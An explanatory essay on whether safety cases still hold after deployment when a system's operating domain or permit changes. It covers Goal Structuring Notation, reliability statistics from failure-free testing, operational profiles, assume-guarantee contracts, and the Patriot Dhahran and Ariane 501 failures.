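# Whether safety cases can assure that a system's operating domain and authority remain valid after deployment

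## What does a safety case claim, and what does it take for granted?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and warships, usually because a regulator or customer requires one. The practice spread in Europe after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. According to Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), operators had until then mostly shown safety by complying with prescriptive codes. Afterwards, regulators increasingly expected operators to make their own argument for safety.

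Safety cases are now used for driverless vehicles on public roads. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

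Any safety case depends on preconditions, which its authors assume to be true without arguing for them. The conclusion holds only while the preconditions do. Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. A regulator read its safety case and approved the shuttle for that route only, in daylight. A year later, the council has re-laid part of the road, moving a pedestrian crossing and adding a cycle lane beside the kerb. The regulator has also amended the permit to exclude the hour when a nearby school closes. The shuttle still has the same software and sensors, and it would pass every test it passed a year ago. Whether the safety case still shows that the shuttle is acceptably safe depends on exactly what its authors claimed.

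### The closing words of the definition

BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, is typical in limiting the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, taken from Defence Standard 00-56, ends with almost the same words.

Kelly goes through a similar definition term by term. It includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unobtainable, so authors have to compare the risk with some level that people tolerate. It refers to context because "context-free safety is impossible to argue". Almost any system can do harm if misused, even an ordinary house brick, which is Kelly's example. Authors therefore need a section on scope, listing what they have left out, such as sabotage, and how long they expect both the system and the argument to last. If the shuttle's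 safety case had included a statement that its argument held only until the next roadworks, the regulator would have known that the argument no longer held.

Some definitions of a safety case don't mention the operating environment. Koopman and Widen (2024) compare the standards that apply to driverless cars in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their summary of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a safety case is an argument based on evidence that engineers compile during development, and the definition doesn't cover where the vehicle will drive. They add that in practice the industry presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and attributes any later safety defect to faulty development or manufacturing. This approach doesn't obviously account for roads that change after the vehicle is sold.

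None of these definitions explicitly mentions permission either. The word "application" implies it, because a regulator accepts a safety case for a particular use and can later narrow that use.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Kelly had reviewed many safety cases, and found that authors often presented hundreds of pages of analysis and left the reader to guess how it bore on safety. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing the argument so that readers can follow it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. A *goal* is a claim. A *strategy* explains the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it, and a *solution* is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report. A *context* node holds information that readers need in order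 to interpret a claim, or points to a document that contains it. An *assumption* is, in the standard's words, "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". (There is also a *justification* node, for explaining why the author chose a particular claim or strategy.)

Arrows with solid heads mean that one node supports another. Arrows with hollow heads attach context and assumptions. A very small argument for the shuttle could have five nodes:

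| Node | Kind | Text | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the hospital route in daylight | Top |
| C1 | Context | Route specification, issue 1 (March survey, daylight, up to 25 km/h) | Beside G1, hollow arrow |
| A1 | Assumption | The operator holds a permit for driverless passenger service on this route | Beside G1, hollow arrow |
| G2 | Goal | The total risk from all identified hazards is below R | Under G1, solid arrow |
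| Sn1 | Solution | Hazard analysis and test report | Under G2, solid arrow |

A strategy node reading "argument over all identified hazards" could sit between G1 and G2, but the standard lets authors leave the strategy implicit.

The solid arrows show how the argument is supported. The test report is meant to establish G2, and G2 to establish G1, so a sceptical reader can check at each step whether the support is good enough. C1 and A1 sit to the side, and no solid arrow links either of them to evidence, because the rules allow only goals and strategies to have support beneath them. Both nodes also apply to everything under G1 without the author having to repeat them, so an engineer who opens the test report a year later may find no reminder that the results concern the road as it was last March.

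There are sometimes good reasons to leave a statement unsupported. Adelard, a safety consultancy that contributed to the standard, explains that an assumption can mark a point that another party settles. A1 is one such assumption, because the shuttle's manufacturer cannot establish by testing that a permit is in force. When several systems interact, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly suggests arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration, and leaving System B to its own safety case.

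The 2021 standard has two optional extensions that soften the rule. Authors can mark a context link with a reference to a separate argument for trusting it, and critics can attach counter-evidence to any node, including an assumption, and cross the node out if the challenge succeeds. Someone has to go back to the diagram to use either extension, but the standard requires only that an argument reflect the true state of the evidence "at the time of writing".

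Readers may also disagree about whether a context node makes a claim. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, finds three possible readings of a node that refers to the definition of a control system. The node's author may be asserting that the system in operation matches the definition, identifying which system the argument is about, or pointing to a document where the reader can look up details. Only the assertion can be false, so only a reader who takes the node that way has a reason to check it. C1 is similarly ambiguous. It may just explain what "the hospital route" means, or it may claim that the road still matches the survey.

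Graydon proposes using context nodes only to explain terms and putting anything that must be true elsewhere, preferably in a goal with its own evidence. For the shuttle, this would mean adding the goal "the road matches the March survey", supported by an inspection report. That would be an improvement, but the report, like the survey, would describe the road only as it was on a particular date.

### The claim as a conditional

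C1 describes the shuttle's *operating domain*, meaning the conditions a system is meant to be used in: place, weather, users, inputs and tasks. In automated driving, the written specification of that domain is the *operational design domain* (ODD). *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the standard definition from the engineering body SAE, which covers the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as weather, geography, time of day and road features. A1 records the operator's *authority*, which is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to operate in a stated place for a stated purpose and time.

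Let D stand for "the shuttle is inside its operating domain", A for "the operator has authority to run it there", and R for the highest risk that the regulator will tolerate. The five nodes then come to a conditional:

**If D and A hold, then the risk is below R.**

Evidence for this conditional is not evidence for D or A. A thousand test runs on the road as it was in March show how the shuttle behaves under those conditions, but not whether the road is still the same. The roadworks don't refute the safety case, since the conditional may still be true. But because D is now false, nobody can use the conditional to conclude anything about today's risk.

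Some simple probability shows how much depends on this. Let H mean that D and A both hold, and S that the risk is below R. Then

P(S) = P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H).

The tests provide evidence about P(S | H), the chance that the shuttle is safe enough if its preconditions hold. The safety case provides none about P(S | not H), the chance that it is safe enough if they don't, so a cautious regulator can count only on the product P(S | H) × P(H). Suppose the regulator puts P(S | H) at 99% but, after a year of roadworks, puts P(H) at only 60% (both numbers are invented). The product is about 59%. Further testing that removed nine tenths of the remaining doubt about P(S | H) would raise it to just under 60%. If someone instead spent a morning walking the route and reading the permit, and came back 95% sure that both still met the preconditions, the product would rise to 94%. In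 the story above, the walk would reveal a crossing in the wrong place, so P(H) would fall to zero and the regulator would have no argument that the shuttle was safe enough or that it wasn't.

Authority matters to a safety case partly because the terms of a permit, such as its hours and speed limits, often fix part of the environment that the safety case assumes. It also matters because a level of risk is acceptable only if somebody with the right to accept it has done so. A is therefore a condition on the word "acceptably" even where it makes no difference to the chance of a crash, as when a shuttle is still running a minute after its permit expires.

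Someone also has to keep the system inside D. Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineers have often left this to human operators, such as a pilot who is expected to stay out of extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has no such person on board, so by default it has to enforce its own limits. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A *runtime monitor* checks, while the system runs, whether a stated condition still holds. A *safe state* is the condition to which a system goes when it can no longer continue safely, and for a road vehicle that often means stopping. Despite its name, a safe state can still create problems for others. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency services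 of robotaxis interfering with their work, and note that a vehicle that has immobilised itself to avoid a crash can cause such interference.

### How a precondition fails

A precondition can be false from the start. The surveyor may have missed the gate where ambulances leave the hospital, or the permit may have covered only trials without passengers. Graydon describes how such an error could survive a review if two people read the same symbol differently. One takes the node about the operating context as a statement of scope, with nothing to check. The other finds a description of the operating context in the document behind the node and assumes the review has already confirmed it. Neither is careless under their own reading of the notation. The example is hypothetical, and Graydon does not show how often this happens in practice.

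A precondition can also be true on the day of approval and become false later, as with the re-laid road and the amended permit. Street conditions can change within hours. Koopman and Widen list cases in which one robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and others dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape away from emergency scenes. In another case, a group of robotaxis stopped, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert did not involve the street where they stopped, so an inspection that morning could have found that the street matched the specification, unless the specification also covered communications. Hawkins includes communications among the proposed elements of an ODD.

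A failure is hardest to notice when a precondition is true but narrower than anyone realised. Ryan and McDermid argue that this is a persistent problem with machine learning. People write the ODD in human terms such as daylight, rain and road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the range of inputs it handles well need not match those categories. They give the example of an object-recognition program that labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

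The shuttle's specification may include the condition "daylight" even though all the training images came from summer. A bright December afternoon, with a low sun and long shadows across the road, still counts as daylight, so D is true as written. The permit is in order, and a light-level monitor would detect no problem. This time the fault is in the conditional, which holds only for some smaller domain whose limits nobody has identified, so checking D more often would not help.

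Ryan and McDermid doubt that more data and more detailed specifications will solve the problem. They think these will close a few more gaps at best, and may create false confidence. They would rather have engineers probe the trained network to find out where it works, then design monitors and other protections for the cases where it doesn't. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

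## Why does a reliability figure hold only for the conditions it was measured in?

A safety case would usually express the shuttle's clean test runs on the March road as a reliability figure, such as a maximum number of failures per million miles. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure" for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be a length of time, a number of operating cycles or a distance. The conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. An engineer who quotes the figure assumes that the system will stay within the stated interval and conditions.

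A bearing wears faster in dust, so its reliability depends on where it is used. Software doesn't wear out, but its reliability also depends on its environment, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and any fault in it has been there from the start. Its failures look random because the outside world supplies the inputs, and the program fails when an input reaches a fault. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how often it receives inputs it mishandles. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

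### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a vehicle has a small probability p of failing in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). After n clean miles, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

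Three million failure-free miles therefore support a claim of at most one failure per million miles. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same relation for hours of operation, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence. A single failure during the test would raise the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million miles to support the same claim.

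The derivation treats the miles as independent trials, all with the same p, and independence is the easiest part of this to overlook. A thousand clean shuttle runs would put the limit at 0.3% per run. But if the runs all took place in the same fortnight, past the same parked cars, many were nearly repeats. If the ten runs in each batch were bound to have the same outcome, the tester has only a hundred independent trials, and the limit is 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One plausible reason is that a long clean record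 may come from a reliable system or from repeating much the same test, whereas a mixed record at least shows that the tests differed.

A reliability figure also holds only while the system stays the same. Engineers who repair a fault may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to assume the fix made no difference, and keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count, than to start counting again from zero.

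Finally, p stays constant only if the *operational profile* does, meaning how often each kind of situation or input occurs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They also require that the operator detected every failure and that no unnoticed feature of the environment affected the results. In one assessment they describe, the developer said that the software did not depend on GPS signals and had tried to make sure of it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended, so its earlier failure-free hours had depended on GPS reception, a condition nobody had recorded.

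### The limits found in 1993

Even with these assumptions granted, Littlewood and Strigini and Butler and Finelli reached discouraging conclusions about the most demanding uses. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is

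t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. They concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly quantify the reliability of such software. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, the developer's track record and combinations of several kinds of evidence. These helped, but fell far short of what was needed.

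A fleet can drive enough miles to support more modest claims. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day cover three million miles in a month, and companies such as Waymo publish safety statistics based on far more miles than a single test car could drive. For a large fleet, it is harder to know whether future miles will resemble past ones, and the 1993 papers largely set this question aside. Littlewood and Strigini explicitly ignored doubts about whether the tests represented real use. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability p, and noted in a footnote that a changing p would make the problem even harder.

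Engineers in other fields can partly solve this problem by testing under harsher conditions than they expect in use, since a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software because programs tend to fail on particular combinations of events, and seldom from too much of some identifiable stress. When they wrote, nobody knew how to measure the stress of a program's environment well enough to convert a result from one environment to another.

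### A change in the mix of roads

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driverless car fails 0.2 times per million miles on ordinary road and 100 times per million miles in work zones. Its total failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by the share of miles on each. Work zones account for 0.1% of the car's miles one year and 1% the next, because of a programme of road repairs.

| Kind of road | Failures per million miles | Share, year 1 | Contribution, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Contribution, year 2 |
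|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.20 | 99% | 0.20 |
| Work zone | 100 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Total | | | about 0.3 | | about 1.2 |

The failure rate has risen fourfold, although the software hasn't changed and neither kind of road has become more dangerous. If the operational design domain included work zones from the beginning, the car has never left it. A runtime monitor that checked each stretch of road against the specification would find nothing wrong. To detect the change, someone would have to count how often work zones occurred.

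In year 1, a tester would have had about a 41% chance of driving three million miles without a failure. That result would have supported the claim of at most one failure per million miles, which was true in year 1 but is false in year 2.

The old test record still has some value, but it supports a weaker bound in year 2. Only about 3,000 of the three million failure-free miles were in work zones. At 95% confidence, such a record is compatible with a work-zone failure rate as high as 3/3,000, or one per thousand miles, if ordinary road causes almost no failures. With work zones at 1% of miles in year 2, this would mean ten failures per million miles overall, compared with the limit of one per million that the same record supported in year 1.

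More generally, if no kind of situation becomes more than k times as frequent, and the risk within each kind stays the same, the total failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. In the example, k is 10 and the failure rate rose by a factor of 4. If the new conditions include a situation that never occurred in the old ones, there is no such k, and the old record sets no limit on how badly the system might handle that situation. The Ariane 501 rocket is an extreme case. According to a mailing-list discussion titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, its software's inputs in the new environment did not overlap with the old ones at all.

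### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, lets developers argue that a component is *proven in use*, meaning that it has worked well enough for long enough elsewhere that they need not show they followed the standard's design requirements for avoiding systematic faults. According to the IEC's explanation, reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, the previous conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ at all, the developer has to show by analysis and testing that undiscovered faults are unlikely enough for the new use. The failure data must also have a sound statistical basis. The developer still has to calculate the rate of random hardware failures and meet the standard's rules on how the system behaves once a fault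 is detected.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, many developers just want to put numbers into the calculation. They describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, several times what the calculation requires for the intended use. But an operating system keeps information in memory, so a single trial has to be a whole run from start-up to shut-down, including the order and timing of every input. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood say they do not know how the client could show that future use would have the same distribution.

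They blame part of the confusion on the standard's statistical guidance, Annex D of Part 7, which they call sparse and sometimes misleading. The annex does include a condition that test data follow the same distribution as demands in operation, as quoted in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, another mailing-list discussion. One participant there reports that almost everyone agrees the annex is inadequate, but that people disagree a lot about what to add.

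Ladkin and Littlewood defend their strict requirement of identical inputs with a hypothetical case. A particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. The maintainers know the combination, so it never appears in the service history. A new customer's equipment occasionally produces it. The new inputs differ from the old ones in only one respect, but the software fails repeatedly.

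Their example shows that overall similarity can be worthless, but very few systems could meet a literal requirement of identical inputs. A car, for example, would breach it every autumn, when driving conditions change. The factor k offers a less strict test. It allows common situations to become somewhat more common but rules out the maintenance-mode case, where an input that never occurred starts to occur sometimes. However, the test works only for situations that somebody has thought to list, and the customer in the example would not have known to list this one.

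### Carrying evidence into new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a middle way between reusing all the old evidence and throwing it away. Its example is an unchanged driverless vehicle that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. As in the road-repair example, the paper's model defines each set of conditions by which scenarios can occur and how often they do.

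The method is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor specifies a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before seeing the evidence. Here the assessor commits to only a few statements, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in a claim that any distribution consistent with them would give. In the numerical example, the claim is that the failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 in winter, and 80% confident of the same for summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the summer total and 14% of the winter total.

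After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios, from the old conditions, raises it to about 89.9%. Roughly 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so each winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a summer one. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial statements limit how much any amount of winter evidence can raise confidence.

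The result is useful when the new conditions are probably easier, but less so for the re-laid hospital route or the year of road repairs, where the assessor has no good reason to think the new conditions are at least as easy. The 90% is also a judgement. The drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% supports it, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no formula for deriving the 90% from that drop. Summer could bring fewer wet roads and more cyclists, and if the vehicle handled cyclists badly, it would fail more often even though the total share of adverse scenarios had fallen.

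### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the nearby air base had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the failure to how long the battery had been running.

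The Patriot's designers planned for a mobile system in Europe that would shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept batteries at fixed sites and used them against ballistic missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those targets. The battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours.

Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), works out that the stored value was too small by a factor of 1 − 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error was

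360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

The radar used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and it processed only what it found inside a small area around that point, called the range gate. GAO lists how far the range gate moved away from the target:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
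| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At about 20 hours the shift reached half the range gate, and the system could no longer track a Scud.

Skeel traces the failure to the long running time combined with a change to the software. The radar needed only the time between two pulses, so nearly all of the timing error would have cancelled if both times had been slightly too small in the same proportion. But programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to help with fast missiles, and had missed some of the places that needed it. The software was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

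Short deployments would not have revealed the problem, however many there were. A thousand clean deployments of three hours each add up to 3,000 hours, for which the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one failure per thousand hours. The rule treats all hours as interchangeable, so it would give the same limit for the hundredth hour of a continuous run, when the battery was certain to search the wrong place.

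The Army had evidence that the assumption about running time was false. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but they never did, and they assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the corrected tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO reports that it arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A correctly aimed battery might still have missed the Scud, since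 Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all.

### Checking assumed failure rates in service

Operators can also compare the failure rates assumed in a safety case with those observed in use. Jaradat and Punnekkat (2018), in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, propose a way to do this for hardware components, whose assumed rates often come from a handbook or the manufacturer.

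Engineers start from a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They enter an assumed failure rate for each component and calculate the probability of the dangerous event. They then identify the components that matter most and calculate how far each one's rate could rise before the system missed its safety target. They record this maximum and the assumptions behind it in a *safety contract*, which they link to the part of the safety argument that relies on it. In service, a monitoring program divides the number of failures by the total hours of operation. If the result reaches the maximum, the program flags the contract as broken, and the engineers know which part of the argument to revisit.

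Jaradat and Punnekkat illustrate the method with driverless warehouse vehicles that must detect obstacles, including people. For the vehicle's control system, the assumed rate is 4 × 10⁻¹³ failures per hour and the maximum is 3.41 × 10⁻¹². By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need almost 9 × 10¹¹ hours without a failure to show that the true rate was below this maximum, or 100 years for a million vehicles. A single failure would break the contract, while having none in any realistic period would prove very little. But the maximum is stricter than it needs to be, because the example compares the probability of failure over a year with a target set per hour. With an hourly calculation, the maximum would be close to 10⁻⁷, and a thousand vehicles running continuously without a failure could show that the rate was below it in about three and a half years.

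One assumption in the control system's contract is that the system operates in an environment similar to the one where the rate was estimated. The monitoring program doesn't check this directly. A harsher environment would show up only as extra failures, and no one could tell from the failure count alone whether the environment or a bad batch of components had caused them.

The higher failure rate might also show up late, because the program averages over the whole time since monitoring began. Suppose the car in the road-repair example had driven ten million miles at 0.3 failures per million before the repairs started, and its contract allowed one per million. At the new rate of 1.2, the cumulative average would be expected to take another 35 million miles to reach the limit. An average over only the most recent miles would respond sooner, but it would rest on fewer failures and so raise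 more false alarms.

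## How does testing correctness differ from checking domain and authority?

When monitoring shows that warehouse vehicles are failing more often than expected, engineers still have to find out whether the vehicles are defective or are working in conditions they weren't designed for. They may also need to check whether the vehicles had permission to be in that part of the warehouse. These questions concern *internal correctness* (whether a system meets its specification when the specification's assumptions hold), *domain validity* (whether its specification and evidence cover the conditions it now faces) and authority.

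Engineers check correctness by comparing the system's behaviour with its specification, usually in a set of tests. The manufacturer can do this before the system leaves the factory, and the result changes only if someone alters the system or a part wears out. To check the domain, someone has to look at the system's current surroundings. The result can change within minutes, even if nobody touches the system, and people or sensors on the spot are better placed to know it than the manufacturer. To check authority, someone has to consult the current decision of whoever grants it. The grantor can change that decision at any moment, and nobody else knows until the grantor tells someone.

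The answers can combine in eight ways, as the hospital shuttle shows:

| Would pass its tests | In its domain | Has authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The shuttle drives the surveyed route in daylight with a valid permit |
| Yes | Yes | No | It drives the same route during the school hour that the regulator has just excluded |
| Yes | No | Yes | The council has moved a crossing, but the permit still covers the road |
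| Yes | No | No | It follows a diversion down a street that neither the survey nor the permit covers |
| No | Yes | Yes | A software fault makes it brake late on the surveyed route |
| No | Yes | No | It brakes late on that route after the permit has expired |
| No | No | Yes | It brakes late at the crossing that the council moved |
| No | No | No | It brakes late on the diversion |

A test suite can distinguish the top four rows from the bottom four, but it can't separate the rows within either group.

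In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division for agents that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot observes anything, one layer checks that the caregiver may give this instruction and that the plan follows the home's rules. Once the robot's sensors have observed the building, a second layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot is moving, a third layer stops it if a resident steps into the corridor. They argue that no single safeguard can do all three jobs, because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. A single program could presumably run each check at the right moment, but they would count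 it as three layers.

They also include "authorisation regimes" in the operational design domain. This is convenient because the robot needs both suitable conditions and permission before it enters a room, but it could suggest that sensors can confirm both.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can use an *assume-guarantee contract* to formally record what each component of a large system needs and what it delivers. The contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what the designer assumes about the component's environment and G is what the designer promises "whenever the assumptions hold" (*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, 2026). Suppose the contract for the shuttle's brake controller assumes an ice-free road and guarantees a stop within 12 metres from 25 km/h. If the shuttle slides for 40 metres on ice, the controller hasn't broken its contract, because A was false.

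*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) makes this explicit by writing every contract in *saturated* form, which replaces G with

(not A) or G.

Exactly the same components satisfy the contract before and after this change. On an icy road, "not A" is true, so the controller meets the rewritten guarantee whatever it does. It can break the contract only by failing to stop in time on a road without ice.

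*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives an extreme example from research on automatically generating systems that meet a specification. The system must grant each request at the next step, assuming that requests never cease and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the user must either give up or ask again, and either choice makes the assumption false. The paper therefore proposes requirements beyond correctness, such as "Don't Be Lazy" and "Cooperate".

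More testing within A cannot fill this gap. Two brake controllers could behave identically on roads without ice, but on ice one might pulse the brakes while the other locks the wheels. Every test within A would give the same result for both, so no number of these tests could show which one the shuttle has. The tests also would not show whether there is ice on the road this morning.

Testers could try the controller on ice, which is outside A. If it did well, its designer could offer a contract with a wider assumption and the same guarantee. Such a contract *refines* the old one, according to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026). But someone would still have to check that the shuttle was within the limits of the wider domain. The designer could also promise that the shuttle will stay in its depot whenever the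 air temperature is below 3°C, but that would add the assumptions that the thermometer works and that roads don't freeze in warmer air.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 such assumptions from 104 research papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They infer that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. The survey covers only what researchers wrote down, so it can't show how often an unstated assumption led to a failure.

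Bensalem and colleagues object that all-or-nothing guarantees are too brittle for language-model agents. They prefer contracts in which a small violation of A weakens G only in proportion. This might work for brakes, since a slightly wetter road usually means a slightly longer stop. Such contracts require a way to measure how far behaviour has strayed, and they say nobody yet has one for the meaning of language. Such contracts also don't suit permits, which are either in force or not, or some physical systems, which fail completely as soon as one number passes a limit, as the first Ariane 5 rocket did.

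### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which measured its orientation and movement. Both ran nearly the same software as the units on Ariane 4. Part of this software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could resume a countdown halted in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common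 software. The alignment function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless.

One of those results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such operations. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep these three in range. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

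About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the conversion in the standby unit. This caused a software exception, and the unit shut down, as the specification required after any such exception. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air pressure tore it apart. The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the units failed.

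The shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since a healthy standby unit could take over. It gave no protection here because both units had the same software and were on the same trajectory.

In the language of contracts, A was the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay in range, and Ariane 4's flight path made it true. More Ariane 4 flights would only have added evidence that the software worked. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously, even beyond the environmental conditions expected for Ariane 5, but didn't test it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault. The project team ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the real units. The team had originally planned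 to include the units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

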